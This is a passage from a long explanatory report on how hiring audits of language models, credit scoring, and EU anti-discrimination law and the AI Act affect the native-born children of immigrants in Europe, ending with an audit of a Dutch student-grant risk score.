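The score differences are small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. They can still matter because employers would probably invite only candidates above some cutoff, and ChatGPT's scores were bunched together, with 42% at exactly 70 and another 25% at exactly 50. At a cutoff of 60, 74.9% of candidates with Dutch names would be invited, compared with 69.2% of all other candidates. At 75, the rates are 18.8% and 16.0%. The gap in percentage points is smaller at the higher cutoff, but the relative disadvantage nearly doubles, from 8% to 15%.

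Lippens concludes that ChatGPT generally discriminated less than human recruiters do, but warns that the names and comparison groups differ too much for a formal comparison. For Turkish names, the results were almost the same. Human recruiters in recent Belgian experiments responded positively to 85 applicants with Turkish names for every 100 with majority names, compared with 86 for ChatGPT at a cutoff of 75. For Arab names, the recruiters' figure was 79, and ChatGPT did somewhat better.

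An employer might also use both software and a recruiter. If ChatGPT passes 86 Turkish-named candidates for every 100 with Dutch names, and a recruiter then applies the usual Belgian ratio of 0.85 to those who pass, about 73 Turkish-named candidates get through both stages for every 100 with Dutch names (0.86 × 0.85). Adding software as an extra stage can therefore make the whole process more discriminatory, even if the software is no more biased than a recruiter.

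Candidates with White American names also lost a point, which complicates the explanation because they belong to no disadvantaged minority in Belgium. They may have lost it because their names are unusual in Dutch text. Arab names scored only about half a point below White American ones, which could be chance. Turkish names scored 0.8 points below White American ones, which is harder to attribute to chance.

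Compared with Dutch names of the same gender, Turkish names carried a much larger penalty for women (2.6 points) than for men (0.9 points). Scores also varied widely between individual names. Esma Aydin averaged 63.7, while Meryem Yüksel averaged 68.8, which is above the Dutch average. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each full name appeared only about 40 times, but it means an audit with one or two names per group could easily give a misleading answer.

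Lippens found a clearer disadvantage in jobs that require good language skills, which he interprets as statistical discrimination based on stereotypes in the model's training text. If so, the model applied the stereotype even though the CVs listed the same language skills for every candidate. He also varied how random ChatGPT's answers were, and the bias did not change. Random sampling is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test cannot show whether the bias came from the training text or from later tuning, because both had already shaped the model.

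Lippens's figures are for a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, has since replaced GPT-3.5 with several newer generations of models, which could behave quite differently.

### Dutch tests of newer models

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in a project with UWV, the Dutch employment and social security agency. The models had to answer yes or no to 70 short descriptions of a request, each with arguments for and against. The requests ranged from mortgages to visas, and only two were about a job offer. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more or less likely a "yes" was than for someone with a Dutch name. They are for the Dutch-language version in which only a name signalled the person's background.

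| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moroccan names, all requests | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Turkish names, all requests | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| Moroccan names, undecided requests | −3.4 | +7.8 |
| Turkish names, undecided requests | −2.0 | +4.7 |

A request counts as undecided if the average chance of a "yes" was between 5% and 95%. Of the 70 requests, 20 were undecided with GPT-3.5 and 17 with GPT-4o. On the others, the model almost always gave the same answer whoever asked.

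The two models were biased in opposite directions. GPT-4o was least likely to approve requests with Dutch names, out of six backgrounds tested, three of them American. Favouring minority names is also unequal treatment, since the requests were otherwise identical. When the text explicitly stated the person's background, GPT-4o still favoured Moroccans over the Dutch, but the advantage for Turks almost disappeared.

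Huijzer and Chen suggest that tuning meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected. This is plausible but untested, because their study compared finished models and could not observe the tuning. They also had the models summarise the same texts and found almost no sign of bias in the summaries. A recruiter who uses a language model to summarise CVs may therefore run less risk of bias than one who asks it for a decision, at least with these two models.

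In *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, Burema, Schuth and colleagues (2026) tested four language models for bias in hiring decisions. They stated the applicant's gender or country of origin in some cases and used a first name to suggest it in others. All four models showed some bias and were sensitive to how the instructions were written.

The City of Amsterdam's *Dutch LLM Overview* applies a very similar test, developed with the Dutch interior ministry, to a larger set of models. Each prompt describes an experienced applicant for a job such as data scientist in a single sentence and changes only the nationality (Surinamese, Moroccan or Dutch, for example) or the name (Avinash, Yassine or Daan). The result is the largest difference in hiring rates between any two nationalities:

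| Model | Largest difference in hiring rates |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 3 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, EuroLLM 9B | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Apertus 70B | 0% |

Twelve of the 27 models in the overview had a difference of 2% or less. Newer or larger models were not consistently less biased. GPT-5 had the same difference as GPT-4o, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, had a much lower one. An employer therefore cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another from the same developer.

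The overview does not give the direction of these differences, so GPT-5's 8% could be a disadvantage or an advantage for Moroccan applicants. It also omits the hiring rates, and a model that recommended hiring everybody would have a difference of 0%, which is the problem Webster describes. One sentence about an applicant also gives much less information than a CV, and a model may rely more on a name when it has little other information.

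Both Dutch studies include GPT-4o-mini and EuroLLM 9B. Burema and colleagues found some bias in them, while the overview reports a difference of only 1%. The two results are compatible if the bias is small or mainly concerns gender.

### American audits

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) carried out one of the largest audits, using American names. They tested 14 language models, released over three years, on 24,024 paired job postings each. The direction of the bias reversed between generations of models, and only one of the 14 favoured names associated with white Americans. Models that favoured Black-associated names also tended to favour women's names.

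Earlier American results conflict. Webster cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred CVs with white-associated names to CVs with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. Keita and colleagues cite one by Karvonen and Marks in which interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates once the prompts included realistic details about the employer and the job. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement.

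Keita and colleagues' own audit is more relevant to Europe than most because it includes Arab candidates. They took 2,484 anonymised American-style CVs and made 12 versions of each, for men and women in six ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. Every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the men's versions, while differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

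The Arab versions had different names from the white ones and also mentioned a language and some affiliations. This is closer to a real CV, where several signals of origin usually appear together, but it means the audit cannot show which signal a model responded to.

The change of direction in Gao and colleagues' results resembles the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the Dutch tests, but it may not extend to every European minority. Developers who tune models against discrimination may concentrate on groups prominent in American debates, and GPT-4o's treatment of Turks depended on whether it was given a name or a stated background.

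### CVs that language models write

Applicants also use language models to write their CVs, and the models could add clues to the applicants' origin. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested this in German. They combined 30 real jobseekers' profiles with 40 German and Turkish names and had each model write 1,200 CVs. They then removed the names and personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to guess from the remaining words what kind of name the model had received.

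| Model | Correct guesses, German or Turkish name | Correct guesses, man's or woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50% | 67% |

The classifier identified whether a name was Turkish from the text only about as well as random guessing, which would be right half the time. It did much better on gender because the models used slightly different words for men and women, such as different German terms for a specialist.

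The result is encouraging for applicants with Turkish names who use these models, but it does not show that removing names from real CVs hides an applicant's origin. The name was the only sign of origin in the profiles, whereas a real CV may also list Turkish as a language or mention volunteering for a cultural association. Leininger and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2026), who found that such markers in anonymised CVs can still lead language models to treat applicants unequally.

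GPT-4o-mini sometimes added such a marker itself by listing Turkish as the applicant's mother tongue. It did so too rarely to help the classifier, but an applicant who grew up speaking German would have good reason to delete the line.

### Models built for employers

Much less public evidence exists on ranking models trained for a particular employer, partly because outsiders need the employer's cooperation to test them. The best-known case is American and concerns gender. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of its own CV data, and eventually abandoned it. The tool had learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". An audit that changed only first names could have missed this bias, because it was triggered by an ordinary word elsewhere in the CV.

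Webster also describes a more favourable American result by Kassir and colleagues, who studied 60 models that a commercial platform had built for 26 employers. Across about 400,000 candidates, Black candidates passed at 93% of the rate of white candidates, and Hispanic candidates at 97%. The researchers were affiliated with the platform, which had trained the models to limit such differences. The figures therefore show what a developer can achieve by trying to equalise outcomes, and a model trained on hiring labels without that constraint might do considerably worse.

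*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares general language models with a model designed for hiring. According to Webster, the specialised model was more accurate and its recommendations were more equal between groups. On this evidence, a model built for hiring need not be more biased than general ones, but one proprietary model cannot represent the rest of the market. Fabris and colleagues cite a count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources.

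They also warn in their survey that errors in hiring data differ between groups and are most serious in the labels. If a developer tests a model only against a firm's own labels, a close match could therefore mislead the developer, as it misled St George's.

The CV collections that researchers use often contain no information on origin. The profiles in Leininger and colleagues' study came from a German job-matching company and had no names, ages, genders or ethnicities. Keita and colleagues used a public collection of CVs without names, apparently taken from a CV-building website. Both teams had to invent the candidates' origins. Such data can show how a model reacts to a name, but not how it scores real people with immigrant parents. These people may also differ from the majority in their languages, districts and work histories.

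Other European work has focused on gender, which is easier to record. For example, a Dutch study of CV matching for the job site Nationale Vacaturebank mainly measured differences between women and men.

In FINDHR, a broader EU-funded project, universities, companies and civil society groups developed algorithms, methods and training to reduce discrimination in recruitment software. *Just Hiring! How to Reduce Discrimination when Using Algorithms in Recruitment*, an overview by AlgorithmWatch, one of the participants, describes three toolkits with recommendations for different groups of users. It warns that software that sorts or ranks applicants can reproduce discrimination unnoticed, but gives no figures for how often this happens or how much the project's methods reduce it.

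## Credit scoring: how job histories affect access to loans

Trouble finding work can make it harder to borrow years later. Lenders consider people's job histories when judging whether they will repay, and someone whom employers often rejected may have a shorter history than a former classmate with the same diploma and current wage.

### From the job to the score

A lender's scorecard is a model that predicts from an application whether a loan will go bad. Its features can include income, existing debts, type of contract, time in the current job and recent unemployment. The label is repayment, which lenders define in different ways. FIN-FSA (2025), Finland's financial supervisor, counts a loan as bad mainly if it is more than 90 days overdue and the lender has recorded it as impaired. The Finnish credit bureau Asiakastieto instead predicts whether someone will get a payment default on their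 record within 12 months, and takes their socioeconomic status into account (*Consumer Credit Information, Credit Classifications and Population Information*).

Suppose a lender uses this logistic regression:

chance of a bad loan = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.2 + 0.7T − 0.15y))

*T* is 1 for a temporary contract and 0 for a permanent one, and *y* is the number of years in the current job. Two applicants have the same vocational diploma, wage and debts, and ask for the same loan. One has a permanent contract and has been in the job for five years. The other has a temporary contract and started six months ago. The table also shows what would happen if they differed only in contract type or only in years in the job.

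| Contract | Time in the job | Sum | Chance of a bad loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Five years | −2.95 | 5.0% |
| Permanent | Six months | −2.28 | 9.3% |
| Temporary | Five years | −2.25 | 9.5% |
| Temporary | Six months | −1.58 | 17.2% |

If the lender earns €100 on a good loan and loses €900 on a bad one, it breaks even when the chance of a bad loan is 10%. It would therefore refuse only the applicant with both disadvantages. If that applicant's parents are immigrants, and the applicant started late in an insecure job because employers had rejected them, those rejections also led to the loan refusal.

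### Accurate scores and fairness

The 17.2% may be correct. People on temporary contracts lose their income more often, whatever the reason they have such contracts, and some then miss payments. Suppose 35% of second-generation applicants and 20% of majority applicants are in the last row of the table, and everyone else is in the first. The lender accepts 65% of the second generation and 80% of the majority. Among people who would have repaid, it refuses 32% of the second generation and 18% of the majority.

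One view is that the lender has done nothing wrong, since it treats identical files identically and did not cause the difference in job histories. European discrimination law partly supports this view. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) analyses British law, which is broadly similar to EU law on this point. A lender may not treat someone worse because of their ethnic origin, even if origin does predict repayment. But a neutral criterion that disadvantages an ethnic group can be lawful if it is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim, such as protecting the repayment of loans.

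Sargeant and Magnusson would also ask whether a feature belongs in a true model of default. Hair length is correlated with gender but has no plausible effect on repayment, so a lender could not justify using it. Contract type would probably pass this test, because losing a job can directly cause missed payments. The lender might still have to consider whether another feature predicts repayment equally well but is less closely linked to origin. A record of rent payments might be such a feature, if lenders could obtain it.

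People can accept that the score is accurate and still consider the result unfair, because someone who has already lost out to discrimination by employers is then refused a loan, perhaps for the car they need to reach a better job. People who object may want the lender to equalise approval rates across groups, or the rates at which it refuses people who would have repaid.

In the example, equalising approvals would require the lender to accept another 150 people on short temporary contracts for every 1,000 second-generation applicants. About 124 of them would repay and benefit from the loan, 26 would default, and the lender would lose about €11,000. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) warns that fairness rules can harm the group they are meant to help, because borrowers who default become less creditworthy. That is a serious objection to accepting more of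 the riskiest applicants, but the 124 who would have repaid also have a reasonable complaint if they are rejected. A more accurate score would not settle this disagreement, which is largely about who should bear the consequences of employers' discrimination.

### Applicants whom lenders refused

Lenders observe repayment only for the people they lent to, so repayment is a selective label. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) uses American data to train a model on about 260,000 borrowers whose repayment outcomes are known and apply it to 130,000 later applicants, some of whom may never have received a loan.

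Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid is called reject inference. The simplest method assumes that they would have done as well as accepted applicants with the same score, or somewhat worse. Like the corrections for hiring records, this method can fail when the lender has never accepted anyone with a similar file. A lender can also check with a credit bureau whether the people it refused repaid other lenders, but some of them will have found no other lender. The most direct method is to lend to a few people below the cutoff and record whether they repay. This gives the lender real labels, but some of the loans will go bad.

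In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) used differences in strictness between loan examiners to measure bias. They studied 45,507 first-time applicants at the branches of a British lender that offered small, short-term loans at interest rates of around 600% a year. The branches assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, with a separate rotation for each immigrant nationality, so strict and lenient examiners saw comparable applicants.

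Suppose that out of 100 comparable applicants, a strict examiner accepts 60 and earns the lender £16,000, while a lenient one accepts 70 and earns it £17,500. The ten extra applicants, whom only the lenient examiner would accept, are the marginal ones, and they earn the lender an average of £150 each. If marginal immigrants earn the lender more than marginal native-born applicants, the examiners have held immigrants to a higher standard.

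Dobbie and colleagues found that marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in the long run than marginal native-born applicants. When they used early default as the outcome, however, they found no evidence of bias. Examiners' bonuses depended on how many loans they issued and how few of them defaulted in the first months, and their decisions closely matched a rule for minimising early defaults. Immigrants were more likely to default early than native-born applicants who were just as profitable over time.

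A model trained on early default would probably have ranked immigrants too low for the lender's own purposes, even if its predictions were perfect. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that early and long-run outcomes diverge for people with volatile incomes or unpredictable expenses. If so, insecure work could lower a score partly because the lender measures repayment early. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a model trained on long-run profit would have removed the bias and raised profits by about 61% per applicant in marginal decisions.

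It is less clear that the immigrants would have been better off with the loans. The lender made much of its money from borrowers who topped up their loans repeatedly, and 35% of first loans ended in default. Being refused may have protected some of them from very expensive debt. The study's comparison group, native-born applicants, includes the British-born children of immigrants.

### Banks in France

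The closest European evidence on the second generation comes from tests with people rather than scoring models. In *Testing (tests de discrimination) sur l’accès au prêt immobilier* (2017), the city of Villeurbanne, next to Lyon, sent pairs of testers to local bank branches. All were French nationals whose names and appearance suggested different origins. The summary does not give their birthplaces, but an adviser could easily have taken the minority testers for children of immigrants.

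In the mortgage tests, one man appeared to have no immigrant background and the other appeared to be of sub-Saharan African origin. Both described the same situation: a couple in social housing with one permanent and one temporary job, an income of about €2,600 a month and €3,000 in savings, who wanted to buy a home costing €155,000. Of the 35 branches, 33 gave both men an appointment.

| What happened | Majority man | Man of apparent African origin |
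|---|---|---|
| Branch asked for identification | 14 branches | 27 branches |
| Branch refused the interview because he had none with him | 0 | 5 |
| Adviser told him the most he could borrow | 20 | 10 |
| Only he, or he more than the other, got a better interest rate | 9 | 1 |
| Bank continued with the application on normal terms | 20 | 9 |

One branch offered the majority man 2.20% over 20 years and the other man 2.80% over 25 years. On a loan of €165,000, the second offer would cost about €25,500 more in interest. The longer term alone would account for roughly €10,500 of this, and longer loans often have higher rates. However, the adviser had told the second man that he could not have a 20-year loan.

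In a similar test of start-up loans at 27 branches, a man of apparent North African origin never learned how much he could borrow, at what rate or for how long. The man from the majority population got at least some of this information at almost every branch. Both men's partners had permanent jobs, but at 11 branches advisers took only the majority man's partner's income into account, while the reverse happened only once. If an adviser does not ask about a partner's permanent job, the file lacks a favourable detail, and the applicant's score can be too low even if the formula treats everyone alike.

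The sociologist Jeanne Lazarus, who advised on the tests, suggests three explanations for the worse offers. Advisers may have wanted these customers to go elsewhere, expected them to negotiate less, or considered them riskier. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also ended after the first interview, so they do not show who would have received a loan. With so few testers, some of the difference could come from personality. But the mortgage applicants had the same jobs and income, so employment cannot explain why the banks treated them differently.

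In June 2016, L'Horty, Bunel and colleagues sent six requests for a car loan quote to each of 20 French financial institutions. *Discriminations dans l'accès à la banque et à l'assurance* (2019) reports that these requests, together with their tests of other financial services, showed ethnic discrimination in both access and prices.

Tests of scoring models themselves provide much less evidence about origin in Europe. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) developed a way to test a model for unequal treatment and identify the features responsible, in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024) checks nationality among other traits, and by its measure the risk of unfairness was slightly lower in the model's predictions than in the data. But a comparison by nationality groups second-generation citizens with the majority. No European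 study appears to have measured how accurately a scoring model predicts repayment for the native-born children of immigrants.

The available evidence on how accurately credit models assess disadvantaged borrowers in general is American, and it conflicts. *Credit Scores* (2024) finds that a better model improves predictions most for people with low credit scores. It also cites Blattner and Nelson (2021), who argue that sophisticated models do little for marginalised borrowers because the problem lies in the data about them. The records used in *Credit Scores* did not include race, so it could identify such groups only by age and estimated income. American lenders also use different credit files from European ones, so neither result can simply be applied to Europe.

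### The Finnish decision on scoring by language

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no payment defaults, and the company did not ask about his income. The company relied on an outside scoring service that used his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue.

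The service calculated how common bad credit records were in each group and awarded points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company on 21 March 2018, a date given in EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Sargeant and Magnusson set out its reasoning. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim, but held that this means examining the applicant's own finances and credit history. A lender could not decide solely on the basis of how other people with similar characteristics had behaved. The tribunal then considered the features in turn:

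- Mother tongue led in practice to segregation on ethnic lines, with no acceptable justification. People whose registered language was neither Finnish nor Swedish were also at a disadvantage.
- The company had no evidence that place of residence showed anything about an individual's ability to repay.
- EU law prohibits the use of sex as a risk factor in financial services.
- Age was not justified here, although it might be relevant for young people with little credit history.

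The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, which the company would have to pay only if it did not comply. The Finnish news service MTV Uutiset reported that the company had half a year to comply. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but never filed one. In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who had brought the case, said that other lenders used similar scoring.

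The man belonged to Finland's language majority, but the tribunal's reasoning on mother tongue matters for the second generation. Someone born in Helsinki and registered as a Somali speaker could have lost points under such a system despite speaking perfect Finnish. But the tribunal's list of acceptable features includes income, employment and whether a contract is permanent or temporary, so a lender could follow the ruling and still refuse the applicant with the short temporary contract in the example above.

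Years later, FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) found that some lenders had still never checked whether their scoring criteria were lawful under equality legislation. It also criticised lenders for not always considering whether an applicant's income would continue. If lenders always did so, they could protect borrowers from unaffordable debt, but they would probably also give more weight to contract type.

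### Automated scores and the new credit rules

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused credit to a German consumer because of a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The consumer asked the bureau to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. The dispute reached a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the EU's Court of Justice. The case later influenced the dispute over the Austrian employment service's profiling system.

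SCHUFA only supplied the score, and the lender decided whether to grant the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the CJEU nevertheless applied Article 22 of the GDPR to the score itself, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The article allows such automated decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. As the law firm Michalsons explains, the Wiesbaden court then had to decide whether German law provided a valid exemption. The CJEU's ruling does not require equally accurate scores or equal approval rates for people of different origins.

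The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) requires lenders to assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, in proportion to the size and risk of the loan. According to the European Parliament summary, social networks do not count as a source of such information. Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

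If a lender processes personal data automatically to assess an applicant, the applicant can demand human intervention. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, this includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give one's own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. An applicant whose partner's income is missing from the file could use these rights to have it added. But a review may not change anything for an applicant with a short temporary contract and an accurate score.

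The directive could even make lenders less willing to accept that applicant. The previous directive required a creditworthiness assessment but did not restrict lending based on the result (Library of Congress, 2023). Under the new one, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. This limits how far a lender could lower its cutoff to offset discrimination by employers.

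## European law, missing data on origin, and tested corrections

European law can treat a hiring or credit model as discriminatory even if its developers never gave it information about origin. But someone first has to find out whether the model disadvantages second-generation applicants, and a native-born citizen's file shows no foreign nationality or birthplace. The same missing information limits some of the corrections researchers have tested.

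### Direct and indirect discrimination

The Race Equality Directive, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), is the EU's main law against ethnic discrimination. It covers access to jobs, vocational training, and goods and services such as loans, so employers, employment services and banks must comply with the national laws that put it into effect.

As Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their ethnic origin or something inseparably linked to it. It does not require bad intent, and with few exceptions no business reason can justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a certain ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate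 and necessary way of achieving it.

The program at St George's, which penalised non-European surnames, would probably count as direct discrimination today. A model that ranks applicants lower for speaking another language at home is more likely to count as indirect discrimination. The Austrian employment service argued that its system was lawful because ethnic origin was not among the features, but this argument addresses only direct discrimination.

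Weerts and colleagues give an example from pay that closely resembles the problem of biased labels. An employer who bases new recruits' pay on their previous salaries may be discriminating indirectly against women, because this carries the existing pay gap into the next job. A hiring model that marks people down for long spells out of work could carry earlier rejections forward in the same way. An employer using such a model might be able to justify it, for instance with evidence that people lose relevant skills while out of work.

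A rejected applicant first has to present enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination, and the other side then has to disprove it. The applicant can use statistics but doesn't have to. The law sets no threshold for how large a disadvantage must be, and Weerts and colleagues warn developers not to expect that reaching a certain value on any fairness measure will guarantee compliance. In the earlier Case A, the model that used home language scored the second generation 3.7 points lower on average. If a court considered that a particular disadvantage, the employer would have to show that ranking by home language was necessary for finding good employees. This would be difficult if the only evidence were managers' past hiring decisions.

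The directive does not cover every disadvantage the second generation may face. Its recitals exclude differences of treatment based on nationality (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2000). EU directives also do not protect people from disadvantage because of their parents' class, which matters if class explains much of the employment penalty, as it appears to in Denmark. They prohibit religious discrimination in employment but not in lending, so a Muslim refused a loan because of religion would have to rely on national law or show that the real reason was ethnic origin.

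It is also uncertain when having immigrant parents counts as an ethnic origin. A recent case concerned Danish housing areas where more than half the residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Danish law requires such areas to reduce their share of public family housing, and some tenants lost their leases as a result. Greco notes in *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU* that the descendants include Danish citizens.

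According to *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors such as nationality, religion, language and culture. A person's birthplace, or their parents' birthplace, is not enough alone to establish it. But a category that covers several ethnic origins can be linked to ethnic origin, and indirect discrimination need not affect only one ethnic group. The court left the final decision to the Danish court.

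A difference in a hiring model's scores between people with immigrant parents and the majority may therefore not be enough to prove ethnic discrimination. An applicant might also have to show that the model responds to their language or another trait connected with their ethnic group. However, an employer could not defend a model just by showing that it disadvantages people of Turkish, Moroccan and Somali origin alike.

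### The AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing people's creditworthiness. The list also covers systems, possibly including some profiling models, that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services.

*Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This happens in hiring when employers follow a model's scores and their decisions become labels for the next model. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and take measures against the biases they find.

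These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias | Now, in its wider form since 27 July 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
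| The same duties for systems already on the market by then | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first relevant standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

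The exemption for existing systems could matter as much as the delay. A company that puts a ranking program on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. How long a system stays exempt may depend on whether regulators consider retraining it on newer hiring records a significant change to its design. The Race Equality Directive still applies to exempt systems.

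The July amendment also widened the Act's special permission to use sensitive data, which include data revealing ethnic origin. The permission previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. It now also covers users of those systems, such as employers and banks, and developers and users of other AI systems. This is useful because bias can arise from how an employer uses a program, for example from where it sets the cutoff.

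The permission applies only where using the data is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. The organisation must protect the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The National Law Review reported that EU data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026. The new article does not require employers or banks to test for bias, and it gives them no way to find out where their applicants' parents were born.

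A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but it was not yet law in December 2026. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this position would explicitly let developers use personal data for AI without consent if they have a legitimate interest. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the text could still change.

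The AI Act could eventually make discrimination easier to prove. Under the July amendment, public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain documentation companies produce under the Act if they need it for their work. An applicant rarely knows how a program scored anyone else, but an equality body could ask for the developer's bias tests. There may be few such tests until the high-risk duties apply. In its strategy against racism, the European Commission also planned a 2026 report on the Race Equality Directive, which would cover algorithmic discrimination, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to strengthen application of law*.

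### Registers, surveys and restrictions on ethnic data

The second generation is easier to identify in some countries than in others. In Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, population registers link residents to their parents, so the statistics office can look up where a person's parents were born, even if that person has been a citizen since birth and would never mention a foreign background on a form. Belgium can make similar links, as in Piton and Rycx's study.

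France restricts such data much more. Its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may use objective facts about people, but not a classification by ethnic origin or race. Parents' birthplace is such a fact, and Insee asks about it in surveys, so the French figures on the second generation are good. But a company cannot learn from these surveys which of its own applicants have immigrant parents. Germany also relies mainly on a household survey for information about parents.

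Britain, which is no longer in the EU, asks people to state their own ethnic group. A self-reported group can include the grandchildren of immigrants, whom a question about parents' birthplace would miss. However, applicants who expect discrimination may decline to answer, so those who answer may not be typical.

Greco describes many member states as reluctant to collect ethnic or racial data and argues that this makes discrimination harder to challenge. The EU's anti-racism strategy of January 2026 promises better equality data "in line with national legislative frameworks" (Eunews, 2026). The strategy therefore leaves national restrictions in place.

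A serious argument for restricting such data is that a company or government that can identify people with immigrant parents in order to protect them can also use the information against them. In Denmark, the category of "descendants" that lets researchers measure employment also appears in the housing law under which some tenants lost their homes, and the distinction between Western and non-Western countries came from the Danish statistics office. One possible compromise is for a statistics office to do the matching and release only totals for large groups.

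### An audit of Dutch student grants

The Dutch education agency, DUO, obtained such totals after concerns that its checks on student grants were biased. DUO wanted to find students who received a grant for living away from their parents but still lived at home. Between 2012 and 2023 it gave more than 350,000 students a risk score from 0 to 180, which staff used to help decide whom to investigate.

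Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that the score was a simple rule with three features and did not use machine learning. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents. A score of 60 or more counted as high-risk.

Living close to one's parents can be relevant when checking whether a student has really moved out, but students with a non-European background were more likely to live near their parents and to be in vocational education. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

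DUO did not know the students' origins. It asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for totals showing how many students with each combination of features had a non-European background. The features had four types of education, five age groups and eight known distances, which gives 160 combinations. Since everyone with the same combination got the same score, an auditor could calculate

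share of a group called high-risk = Σ (n × h) / Σ n

Here *n* is the number of people from that group with a given combination, *h* is 1 if the rule classifies that combination as high-risk and 0 if not, and the sum covers all 160 combinations. The auditor doesn't need to know any individual's origin. The statistics office rounded its counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people, so the calculation would be very slightly inexact.

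Holstege and colleagues also tested a method that looks for bias without any data on origin. It starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most, using the students' features. The researchers used 80% of the data to form the clusters and the remaining 20% to check that the differences between them were not due to chance. For 214,599 students in 2014, they found three clusters:

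| Cluster | Students | Called high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

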